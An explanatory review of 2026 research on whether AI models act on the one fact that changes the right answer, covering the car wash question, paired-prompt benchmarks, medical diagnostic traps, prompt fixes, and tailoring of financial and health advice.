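An assistant may not use the decisive fact even when the user supplies it, and one good answer doesn't show that it did. In a question that spread on social media in February 2026, someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but all four assistants in the original post recommended walking.

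In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked a wider range of models the same question and required them to choose one option and give a reason. On the first run, 11 of the 53 chose driving. In ten further runs, only 5 models chose it every time and 33 never did. The question also misled some people, as only 71.5% of 10,000 chose driving.

Perplexity's model Sonar correctly recommended driving on the first run, but for a strange reason. It argued that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the next ten runs it made the same argument but recommended walking every time.

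Repeating the question shows when a correct answer, like Sonar's, was lucky, but it can't show whether a model recommends driving for every trip. Testing for that requires a second question for which driving is the wrong answer, such as how to get to the same car wash to buy a gift card.

### Scoring pairs of prompts

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, score models on such pairs. In one version of each prompt, a condition requires the less convenient action, such as driving. In the other, an edit removes the condition, so the convenient action is right. Write p_A for how often a model chooses the required action when the condition applies, and p_R for how often it chooses the same action after the edit. Two scores follow:

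Selectivity: S = p_A − p_R

Balanced accuracy: [p_A + (1 − p_R)] / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

Suppose a model recommends driving in 95% of its answers about washing the car and 30% of its answers about the gift card. Its selectivity is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65, and its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.825. If the test contained only the car wash prompts, the model's accuracy would be 95%, which is 12.5 percentage points higher than its balanced accuracy.

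This model misses the condition in 5% of cases, which Li and colleagues call under-activation. It acts on a condition that isn't there in 30% of cases, which they call over-activation. The one-sided test overstates the model's performance by half the difference between the two error rates.

| Behaviour | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommends driving | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
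| Always recommends walking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Mostly errs by driving too often | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| Mostly errs by walking too often | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| Makes no errors | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Models with opposite weaknesses can have the same selectivity, so a test should report both error rates as well.

### How distance competes with the purpose of the trip

Li and colleagues first measured how strongly distance and the need for the car each affect the answers of seven open models. Without having the models generate text, they calculated the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the immediate answer and took the natural logarithm of the ratio of "walk" to "drive". A score of zero means the two answers are equally likely, and +5 means "walk" is about 150 times as likely. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for both the car wash and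 a coffee shop, which makes sense to walk to if it is near.

If the need for the car determined the answer, the car wash score would stay below zero at every distance. In six of the seven models, it started well above zero and fell as the distance grew. In all seven, it followed much the same curve as the coffee shop score, only lower, with a correlation of 0.80 to 0.97. The table shows five of the models.

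| Model | Score at 10 m, coffee shop | Score at 10 m, car wash | Average shift due to the condition | Shortest tested distance at which "drive" led for the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

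The condition therefore made driving more likely but did not determine the answer. The need for the car seems to act as one more piece of evidence, which has to outweigh the models' bias towards walking short distances. In GPT-OSS-20B, the condition multiplied the odds of driving by about 7 on average, but without it, "walk" was about 100 times as likely as "drive" for a trip of 10 metres.

GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer mainly because its preference for walking was weak. Even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, it assigned walking only about 2.5 times the probability of driving. The condition had a far larger effect on Qwen3-4B, which still got the answer wrong. Testing only the car wash question would have made it seem that the condition influenced GPT-OSS-120B more.

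A condition that only shifts a model's decision can still be enough to produce the right answer. In another test, the tempting option was a cheaper business that didn't offer the service the user needed. Five of six models chose correctly at every price, although the price still affected how strongly they preferred the right business.

These scores also measure a model's immediate answer, which may change, sometimes for the worse, when the model writes out its reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving in all six phrasings of Li and colleagues' car wash question, but it chose driving in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs. A model's immediate preference may therefore not reliably predict what it tells a user.

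The experiment shows that the models rely on a salient cue, the short distance, but not that corpus frequency is the reason. Much of the training text may recommend walking short distances, but Li and colleagues did not count such advice or vary it in training. Post-training could also have created the preference, or a model may fail to work out what the trip is for.

### Similar mistakes in other everyday questions

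Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts, to see how widespread such mistakes are. In 142 of them, a condition rules out a tempting answer. That answer may be the nearest, quickest or cheapest option, or one that merely sounds suitable, such as a gas station for a tyre repair. The researchers ran each prompt ten times on 14 models and used another model to grade the answers.

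The models got 84.2% of these prompts right on average. They averaged only 61.5% when an object had to be at the destination, as the car does at the car wash, and between 81.7% and 93.3% on the other four types of condition. They also did worse when the misleading cue was stronger. In 19 scenarios with several versions, accuracy was 70.0% with a strong cue, such as a car wash 50 metres from the front door, and 84.3% with a weak one, such as a car wash two miles away.

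When the researchers rewrote the scenarios to remove the condition, average accuracy fell to 73.9%. Some of the right answers to the original prompts may have come from a general preference for the cautious option. But the rewritten prompts also differed from the originals by about ten words, so other changes may have affected the answers.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out, such as one that involves carrying water in a slotted spoon. The requests include numbers that can prompt a model to calculate. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but it pointed out the problem and declined in only 54.8% of cases. The researchers kept requests that another model had failed, so this result doesn't show how often models fail in ordinary use. Every request was also impossible, so a model that objected to everything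 would have scored 100%.

In a follow-up test, the researchers looked at answers that had noted the problem but gone along with the request anyway. When they asked four models about the underlying fact in isolation, the models corrected more than 90% of these answers. The models had the knowledge but failed to act on it. Their having the knowledge is less surprising here, because these answers had already mentioned the problem.

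### CORE-100

Li and colleagues built a second benchmark, CORE-100, to measure selectivity properly. It has 100 scenarios in which a small edit reverses the right answer. For example, the user has to move a couch, which is too heavy to carry, in one version and a lamp in the other. The two versions of each scenario differ in length by at most two words.

The researchers started with 141 candidate scenarios and kept only those for which at least four of five judges agreed on the best action in each version. They set the final wording before running any model on it. Ten models then answered each prompt seven times by choosing between two options.

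| Model | Chose the required action when the condition applied | Chose it when the condition was absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.64 |
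| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models acted on a condition that was absent more often than they missed one that was present. Testing only scenarios where the condition was present would therefore have overstated every model's score, and it would have ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first instead of fourth. The human figure is somewhat too high because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which scenarios to keep.

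In these scenarios the models more often erred by treating a lamp as if it were a couch, which means they rejected the obvious answer when it was right. This complicates the idea that assistants fall back on the obvious answer. Post-training may have made the models cautious, or they may have learned to treat questions of this kind as trick questions, but Li and colleagues tested neither explanation. They also didn't measure which action people recommend more often in text, so errors in either direction could come from favoring the more common advice.

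Models still made the car wash type of mistake when the researchers tested them in July 2026. When an object had to be at the destination, the models chose the required action 73% of the time, compared with 92% to nearly 100% for the other types of condition. GPT-5.4 scored 47% on this type and 100% on all the others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed few or none, although the viral question may have been in some models' training text by then.

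Stating the reason helped models that tended to miss the condition. The researchers added a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" and compared it with a clause of similar length about the colour of the couch's cover. The relevant clause raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points more than the irrelevant one did. Models that rarely missed the condition had little to gain.

### Medical cases in which one fact changes the diagnosis

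Such mistakes would matter far more in medicine. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair has a control case and a "trap" case, in which a language model replaced the key evidence with evidence for a different disease. The name refers to the Einstellung effect, psychologists' term for persisting with a familiar solution after it has stopped fitting the problem.

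In one pair of cases, a 22-year-old man has sudden stabbing chest pain, a fast heartbeat and shortness of breath. In the control case he has had a collapsed lung before, which suggests another one. In the trap case he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein, which suggests that a clot has reached his lungs. Both cases mention a relative who had a collapsed lung. The model in this example diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

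Chen and colleagues report three scores. Baseline accuracy is the share of control cases that a model gets right, and robust accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gets both cases right. The bias trap rate covers only the pairs whose control case the model got right, and is the share of those in which it gave the trap case the same diagnosis. Readers can calculate from the three scores how often it gave the trap case some third diagnosis.

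| Model | Control right (baseline accuracy) | Both right (robust accuracy) | Control right, and trap also right | Control right, but same diagnosis for the trap (bias trap rate) | Control right, but a third diagnosis for the trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
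| Baichuan-M2-32B | 45.0% | 7.2% | 16% | 66% | 18% |
| Lingshu-7B | 14.9% | 3.2% | 21% | 37% | 42% |

The percentages in the last three columns are out of only the pairs whose control case the model got right. The medical models, Baichuan-M2 and Lingshu, did no better than the general ones. None of the 17 models and systems that the researchers compared with their own got both cases right in more than 15.8% of pairs.

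These scores are very low, partly because the cases are hard. The researchers chose control cases for which the source data put the probabilities of the right diagnosis and its main rival within half a percentage point of each other. A model that chose at random between the two diseases in every case would have a bias trap rate of 50%, close to GPT-5's 52%, even though it had no tendency to stick with one diagnosis.

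A fairer comparison leaves out cases where the model diagnosed a third disease in the trap. In the remaining cases, GPT-5 kept its original diagnosis 64% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 59%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 75%. All three did so more often than the 50% expected by chance, but by much less than the headline scores suggest. Selectivity would be an even better measure, but it can't be calculated from the published scores because they don't include how models diagnosed the trap after getting the control wrong.

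The bias trap rate can also make a weak model look good. Lingshu-7B has the lowest rate in the table only because it often gave a third diagnosis. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models can be more prone to the effect because they have learned the usual patterns so well. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fit that conclusion, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Baichuan-M2 don't. The researchers also found no meaningful link between a model's size and its robustness.

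They divided the mistakes of three models into types according to the reasoning the models wrote down. For GPT-5, the shares appear to be as follows:

| Type of failure | What the written reasoning contains | Share of GPT-5's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Blindness | No mention of the key evidence | 35% |
| Underthinking | The key evidence, but too little analysis of it | 43% |
| Overthinking | An explanation that forces the evidence to fit the wrong diagnosis | 22% |

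In about two thirds of its errors, GPT-5 had mentioned the fact that should have changed the diagnosis. So even when an assistant repeats a fact in its answer, a user can't assume it has taken that fact into account. These shares are approximate, because GPT-5 itself sorted the errors and human experts checked only a sample. Written reasoning may also leave out what determined the answer.

Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96.1% of them, so flawed cases probably explain few of the errors. However, the scoring is stricter than medical practice because it allows only one diagnosis. A physician who saw the man with chest pain would consider both diseases and probably order a scan.

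Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to associations between general symptoms and common diseases. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* gives a similar explanation for mistakes on unusual medical questions and cites McCoy and colleagues' work on probability. The explanation is plausible, but MedEinst did not measure how often each diagnosis occurs in training text. Like the car wash studies, it shows that models fail to use evidence, but not that frequency in the training text causes the failure.

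### Whether better prompts help

Some early fixes for the car wash question looked very effective. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times with each of several sets of instructions. The model never recommended driving when it had no instructions, but it did 85% of the time with a template called STAR, which made it write down the situation, task, action and result before answering.

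Supplying more facts instead of the template helped less. Only 30% of answers were right when the prompt said that the user was at home and the car was parked in the driveway. The template seems to have worked by making the model state the goal. With the template, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 right answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones.

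*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) then tested the same template under more realistic conditions. It used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and included the template in an interview-coaching product's standing instructions, which ran to more than 60 lines.

| Instructions | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Short prompt built around the template | 100 of 100 |
| Long product prompt, first user profile | 0 of 20 |
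| Long product prompt, second user profile | 6 of 20 |

Jo suspects that instructions such as "Lead with specifics" made the model commit to an answer before it reasoned. In one reply from a separate trial, the model recommended walking, worked through the template, and then told the user to drive. The explanation is reasonable, but Jo didn't test whether accuracy recovered without those instructions. The second study also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without the template, so the newer model may account for part of the perfect score.

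Neither study included a version of the question for which walking was right. The template may have helped the model account for the need to have the car there, or it may have made the model recommend driving more often in general. Wu and colleagues' results have the same gap. Instructions to check whether a request was feasible made two models avoid many more traps, but every request in the test was a trap.

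Li and colleagues used CORE-100 to look for this problem. They tried three added instructions on four models, for 12 preregistered comparisons. The instructions were to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps and resources. Only one comparison still showed a gain in selectivity after they corrected for the number of tests. They separately analysed a fourth instruction, which was to imagine that the most important object or place was missing.

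| Model and instruction | Change in p_A | Change in p_R | Change in selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, break the goal into steps | +0.033 | −0.009 | +0.041 |
| GPT-5.4, list the necessary conditions | +0.004 | +0.049 | −0.044 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, break the goal into steps | −0.054 | +0.002 | −0.056 |
| DeepSeek R1, imagine something missing | −0.003 | +0.308 | −0.311 |

The first row is the successful comparison, and its gain is small. The changes don't subtract exactly because of rounding. Breaking the goal into steps resembles Jo's template, but it slightly lowered the selectivity of GPT-OSS-120B. Imagining something missing made DeepSeek R1 act on absent conditions far more often, and a test with only present conditions would have recorded almost no change.

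GPT-5.4 missed about half of the questions like the car wash one and almost no others, so it had the most to gain on those questions. None of the four instructions raised its p_A by more than 0.004, so they corrected hardly any of those mistakes. Yet asking it to list the necessary conditions had seemed to help on HOB, where the share of prompts it got right in all ten runs rose from 65.8% to 74.8%.

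An overall score can hide what an instruction does. With the same instruction, Llama 4 Scout's share of HOB prompts right in all ten runs rose from 51.2% to 57.8%. But the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on prompts where the condition applied, which the instruction was supposed to improve, and rose from 28.4% to 58.2% on prompts where the condition was absent.

Building a system around the model may help more than rewording the prompt. Chen and colleagues built a diagnostic system around Qwen3-32B that searches the medical literature, compares the evidence for each disease and consults earlier cases. It got both cases right in 24.2% of MedEinst pairs, compared with 11.9% for Qwen3-32B alone. Part of the gain came from 853 practice cases drawn from the same data as the test, but the system still reached 19.9% without them.

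### Testing an assistant in one's own field

Anyone who knows a field well can run a small version of these tests. The first step is to write pairs of prompts that differ in one fact, where that fact reverses the right answer. Two further versions are useful: one with an irrelevant detail and one that leaves the fact out. For the question of how long to boil water, the set could look like this:

| What the user mentions | Right answer | What the prompt tests |
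|---|---|---|
| Living at 3,000 metres | Three minutes | Whether the assistant misses the condition |
| Living at 300 metres | One minute | Whether it acts on the condition when it is absent |
| Living at 3,000 metres in a blue house | Three minutes | Whether an irrelevant detail changes the answer |
| Nothing about elevation | Both times, or a question about elevation | Which answer is its default |

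The irrelevant detail is necessary because an answer can change without good reason. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) edited the evidence in 86 medical records and measured how five models' scores for the diagnoses changed. Editing the skin findings strongly changed the scores in 45.0% of tests where those findings were clinically relevant, but also in 29.3% of tests on a group of hernia cases, where skin findings presumably matter much less.

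Experts should then each decide the right answers independently, before they see the assistant's responses. If they disagree about a pair, it is better to drop it, as Li and colleagues did with several medical scenarios. The experts should also agree on how to count responses that cover both cases or ask a question. Forcing the assistant to choose between fixed answers would hide such responses.

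Using a language model to check the labels can bias the test. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) examines pairs of sentences in which one is supposed to be more grammatical. In the English pairs, a single person identified 47% of the labels that most other people rejected, while models that made the same choice identified only 9% to 20%. The models also rejected some good pairs. These were unusually hard for other models, so removing them would have made the test easier. The study concerns grammar, but the same bias could occur in any field where models share a mistaken default.

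Grading has a similar risk. Li and colleagues gave a model a description of each CORE-100 scenario's condition and had it grade answers to both versions. For the version without the condition, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong, apparently because the description led it to grade both versions as if the condition were present. When given only the question, the right answer and the response, it made no mistakes in 480 gradings. A grader should therefore get only the information that applies to the version it is grading.

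Each prompt needs several runs, each in a new conversation, because a model may be right once by luck. Seven runs, as in CORE-100, are enough to separate a reliable answer from an occasional one. The runs should use the same standing instructions as the real product, since Jo's template failed only when other instructions surrounded it.

Adding more pairs usually improves the estimate more than adding more runs, because repeating the same pairs provides no information about other cases. With 100 pairs, the margin of error for selectivity in CORE-100 was about 0.05 to 0.10. With 25 pairs, it would be roughly twice as large, so the test could identify a very poor assistant but not rank two good ones.

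These steps measure whether the condition changes the answer. To find out whether the errors lean toward a common answer, the tester also has to estimate which answer is common, and among whom. The prompts that leave out the fact show one assistant's default answer, and running them on several assistants shows whether they share it. To estimate what writers recommend most often, the tester could count the recommendations in a sample of web pages on the subject. Popularity measures such as Wikipedia page views are little use because they apply to names, not advice.

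The test should include some questions whose common answer is the cautious one and some whose common answer is not. Otherwise a preference for caution could look like a preference for common answers, or hide one. If the errors match the common answer in both groups, the assistant probably leans toward common answers. Showing that it does so because of how often those answers appear in the training text would take an experiment that changes that text.

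The final step is to count the two kinds of error separately and weigh each by how many people it affects and how much harm it does. Suppose an assistant has the error rates from the earlier example, and 10,000 people tell it their elevation and ask how long to boil water. About 300 of them live high enough to need to boil it for three minutes.

| Assistant | People told to boil for too short a time | People told to boil for longer than necessary |
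|---|---|---|
| Misses the condition in 5% of cases and acts on it when absent in 30% | 15 | 2,910 |
| Always says "one minute" | 300 | 0 |

The first assistant has a selectivity of 0.65 and the second has a selectivity of zero, but the second gives far more people the right boiling time. The first protects 285 people from underboiled water but leads 2,910 to waste fuel. The first assistant is the better choice only if underboiling does more than about ten times as much harm as wasting two minutes of fuel, which seems likely where the water is unsafe.

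## Whether financial and health advice follows the person's circumstances

Most of the tests described so far changed one fact that decided the right answer, but personal advice often depends on many facts. How someone should invest depends on their age, income, debts, plans and attitude to risk, and regulators expect professional advice to suit the client's circumstances as a whole. A model may mention all of these facts in its reply even though only one or two affected its recommendation.

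### Which facts shape a recommended portfolio

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, looked for this problem with 1,000 invented clients. The clients were 25 to 75 years old and differed in income, savings, debts, dependants, investment timeline and stated risk tolerance, among other traits. Ross and Lo made these traits almost unrelated to one another, so a 25-year-old was about as likely as a 75-year-old to have large savings. This makes some clients unrealistic but helps separate the effect of age from that of wealth. Four OpenAI models then divided each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency.

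To find out which facts drove the recommendations, Ross and Lo fitted a much simpler model, called a surrogate, that predicts the recommendation from the client's facts. One surrogate was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree splits the clients into groups by one fact at a time, such as whether they called themselves conservative, so that clients in the same group received similar advice. A fact gets more weight the more its splits reduce the differences in advice within groups. The weights are informative only if the surrogate predicts well, and for GPT-4o's stock recommendations it explained 88% of the variation.

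Ross and Lo then measured how unevenly the weight was spread. If s_j is the share of the total weight that belongs to fact j, feature concentration is the sum of the squared shares:

FC = Σ_j s_j²

The table shows three imaginary advisers who know four facts about each client.

| Adviser | Risk tolerance | Age | Income | Timeline | Feature concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all four equally | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
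| Relies mainly on one | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Uses only one | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

GPT-4o's stock recommendations scored 0.78, and risk tolerance accounted for nearly all of that score. Ross and Lo write that risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight in most models, and that GPT-5.4 spread its weight more evenly. Their detailed results are more mixed. The next table shows which fact carried the most weight for each of four types of investment when the models had no web search.

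| Investment | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 Nano | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | Risk tolerance, 88.2% | Risk tolerance, 68.9% | Risk tolerance, 53.5% | Risk tolerance, 55.3% |
| Bonds and similar | Risk tolerance, 74.4% | Risk tolerance, 57.6% | Risk tolerance, 38.9% | Risk tolerance, 51.9% |
| Cash and savings | Risk tolerance, 82.4% | Risk tolerance, 36.5% | Risk tolerance, 22.9% | Liquid assets, 29.8% |
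| Tax-advantaged accounts | Education goal, 83.8% | Education goal, 44.7% | Education goal, 70.2% | Education goal, 72.5% |

The range of 57% to 88% fits the stock and bond recommendations of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Nano, but not those of the other two models. The last row shows that high concentration can be appropriate. The tax-advantaged products included a college savings plan, which is useful mainly to people who expect to pay for someone's education. A model that recommends the plan for that reason is correctly taking the person's circumstances into account.

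### What web search changed

Ross and Lo repeated the test with web search, which they had to require because the model almost never searched when it was only allowed or encouraged to. To measure how similar two clients' portfolios were, they added up the smaller of the two holdings in each product and divided that total by the sum of the larger ones. If one client has 60% in a stock fund and 40% in a bond fund, and another has the reverse, the similarity is (0.4 + 0.4) / (0.6 + 0.6), or about 0.67. Identical portfolios score 1.

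| Model | Similarity between clients, no search | Similarity between clients, with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

Search made all four models' portfolios more diversified, although the change for GPT-5.4 was tiny. For three of the models, it also made portfolios more alike across clients. Ross and Lo suggest that the search results steered the models towards a common set of current products. The instructions to look up interest rates, market performance and economic conditions may have contributed, because these are the same for every client. Searches about the client's own situation might have had a different effect.

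The effect on feature concentration was uneven. For GPT-4o's cash recommendations, the weight of risk tolerance fell from 82.4% to 42.1%. Ross and Lo report that concentration rose by 16% for GPT-4o's stock recommendations, but this conflicts with their finding that the weight of risk tolerance fell from 88.2% to 80.8%. With a weight of 80.8%, concentration could be at most 0.808² + 0.192², or about 0.69, which is lower than the original 0.78.

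A convincing explanation is weak evidence that a portfolio fits the client. Two other models compared the explanations GPT-5.4 wrote with and without search for 100 clients. They judged the explanation written with search more relevant to the client in 37% of comparisons and less relevant in about 3%, even though search had made the portfolios more alike.

### Whether risk tolerance deserves so much weight

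Someone who can't bear to lose money should hold fewer stocks than someone who welcomes risk, so a large weight on risk tolerance may be reasonable. Ross and Lo cite Fieberg and colleagues, who found the same pattern in a larger set of models and considered it broadly appropriate. Ross and Lo reply that an adviser must also consider whether the client can afford a loss. For example, a person who needs the money for a house next year may enjoy risk but can't afford to lose the money.

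There is also no agreed right portfolio for each client. Ross and Lo argue that they don't need one, because no sensible rule would depend almost entirely on a single fact. This is a good argument against GPT-4o's stock recommendations but a much weaker one against GPT-5.4's, where other facts carried about 45% of the weight and nobody has established what the figure should be. Feature concentration also doesn't measure whether a fact pushes the advice in the right direction. A model that recommended more stocks to people about to need their money could still get a low concentration score.

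Relying on stated risk tolerance is riskier if people's answers are unstable. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a US survey in which people answered the same four-option question about risk in 2007 and 2009. In 41% of households, the person chose a different answer the second time. The researchers gave seven recent models the details of 800 of these households, once with each answer and everything else unchanged. Where the answer had changed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

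Some of these people had probably changed their minds, since the 2008 financial crisis fell between the interviews. But answers from a smaller study, which repeated a risk question after six months with no crisis in between, led to similar swings in advice. The models also used other facts about clients, but how much these mattered depended on the client's answer to the risk question. At the highest risk rating, the models recommended about 85% stocks to clients under 40 and 55% to those aged 60 or over. At the lowest rating, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks to any of 100 clients, regardless of age or wealth.

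Telling the models that a client's answer about risk was unreliable made most models' advice steadier, but it also pulled the advice towards a generic middle allocation. Clients who had said they would take no risk at all were advised to put 22% of their money in stocks, up from 4% without the warning. For clients who meant what they said, the warning replaced their stated wishes with a default.

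Asking the client about a changed answer worked better. In a scripted test, an answer one level away from the client's previous one moved the advice by 33.5 points on average. The average shift was only 1.9 points when the adviser first asked about the change and the client said it was a mistake. When the client confirmed the change, the models still adjusted their advice fully. These results are a best case, because real clients may give vaguer replies than the scripted ones.

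### How human advisers compare

Ross and Lo did not test any human advisers, so their results can't show that people would do better. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a study in which 190 professional advisers and nine language models chose among seven portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the AI set-ups grouped clients into cautious portfolios and responded less to differences in circumstances than the professionals did. Some newer models, however, recommended more risk than the professionals, and one GPT-5.2 set-up closely matched the professionals' overall mix of recommendations, though it may not have chosen the same portfolio as they did for each client.

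The human advisers had a different weakness: they projected their own investment preferences onto clients. Similarly, an earlier experiment, *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (2024), found that professionals tended to respond more than lay people to the investor's characteristics, but also to their own income and aversion to risk.

Bakshi and colleagues cite a comparison by Rumpf and colleagues in which a model's advice was about three times as sensitive to stated risk tolerance as human advice was. This result and the King's College London result could both be correct, despite seeming to conflict, because a model can respond strongly to one fact and weakly to the rest. The two studies also used different clients and models.

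Free advice that fits a client less well may still leave them about as well off as paid advice. In the King's College London study, the average human recommendation turned £100,000 into an estimated £230,700 after 20 years, compared with £189,100 for the most cautious AI set-up, assuming the AI charged no fee. A typical adviser's fee of 1% a year reduced the human figure to £190,300. The estimates are for hypothetical wealthy clients.

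### How generic advice can still be an improvement

The results are more favourable when researchers compare AI advice with what people already do. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 US adults describe their finances and ask for advice in their own words. They then simulated people following GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22. For each simulated year, they took a prompt from a participant of similar age, income and employment status, updated its figures and sent it to the model. A second model converted the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then added random pay changes, job losses and investment returns before the next year.

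They judged the results by life-cycle theory, the economics of how people should spread spending and risk over their lives. Its general advice is for people to build emergency savings, own a broad range of stocks, and keep a smaller share of their money in stocks later in life.

| | What respondents did | After following the advice once | After following it every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who owned stocks | About two thirds | 5 to 10 points more | Nearly everyone |
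| Average share of savings in stocks | About 30% | About 5 points more | Up to 40 points more |
| People with less than $10,000 | More than 20% in every age group | Fewer in every age group | Almost nobody from age 30 |

GPT-5.2's advice would therefore move most people closer to the theory. A newer OpenAI model and one from Google gave similar results. This doesn't contradict Ross and Lo, because advice can be much better than what people do now without being closely tailored to each person. Suppose two people own no stocks, and the right shares for them are 50% and 70%. Telling both to hold 60% cuts their errors from 50 and 70 percentage points to 10 each.

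Some of GPT-5.2's advice does look formulaic. It brought up cash reserves in 84% of its replies, although only 6% of respondents had mentioned them. Multiples of 10% made up 31% of its recommended saving rates. More than 98% of the retirement withdrawals it recommended were at or below 4% of savings, a well-known rule of thumb, while the withdrawals implied by the theory were almost always larger.

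The advice also didn't suit people's circumstances when they lost their jobs. Their income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by a similar percentage, even when they had enough savings to avoid it. Missing information doesn't seem to explain this, because the results were similar when the researchers added all the relevant facts to the prompt. A more structured prompt that also asked for professional life-cycle planning did improve the advice. The model apparently used the facts better when the prompt specified what kind of reasoning to use.

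In other ways the advice did respond to what people wrote. When a prompt mentioned financial hardship, the recommended saving rate was about 10 percentage points lower, which makes sense for someone who needs the money now. But the assistants also recommended more stocks to men than to women. About two thirds of that gap came from differences in what men and women wrote. The rest came from stating the writer's gender, as the assistants recommended more stocks for the same prompt when the researchers added that the writer was a man.

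The simulation assumes that people follow the advice exactly, which few would do for a lifetime. It measures how good the advice is by one theory's standards, not how it affects anyone's finances.

### Health advice scored against the user's history

Advice that is harmless for most people can be dangerous for someone with a particular illness. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) studied this using 15,555 health conversations from the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the safety of the replies from 1 to 7, first using only the conversation itself. If earlier chats had revealed something relevant to the user's health, it scored the replies again using a profile drawn from those chats. A conversation counted as high-risk if any reply scored 3 or below.

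| Country | Conversations scored both ways | High-risk without the history | High-risk with the history | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,834 | 29.3% | 44.4% | 1.52 |
| Brazil | 2,772 | 26.1% | 42.7% | 1.64 |
| Nigeria | 566 | 38.3% | 51.8% | 1.35 |
| Pakistan | 485 | 36.5% | 51.1% | 1.40 |

In one case, ChatGPT recommended heavy weightlifting to a user in India who wanted to tone their muscles. The judge scored the reply 6, then lowered the score to 1 after learning that the user had had small-intestine surgery, which made a hernia more likely. Fitness advice had the largest increase in high-risk ratings in all four countries, at 26 to 30 percentage points.

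The profile contained what ChatGPT "could plausibly have known" from earlier chats, but the researchers did not establish that it had this information when it answered. The oldest conversations date from 2022, before ChatGPT had a memory feature. Some of the failures therefore probably happened because the model lacked the user's circumstances, and others may have happened because it had them and didn't use them. The user runs the same risk either way, but a developer would need to give the model access to the history in the first case and improve how it uses that history in the second.

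Some failures did not depend on the user's history. One researcher read 128 of the conversations that the judge had rated high-risk without seeing the profile. In one, the user had severe anaemia and ChatGPT recommended diet and exercise, which could delay urgent treatment. In another, it gave a pregnant user specific doses of medication without suggesting that they consult anyone. The judge could identify these problems from the current conversation alone, so ChatGPT also had the facts it needed to avoid them.

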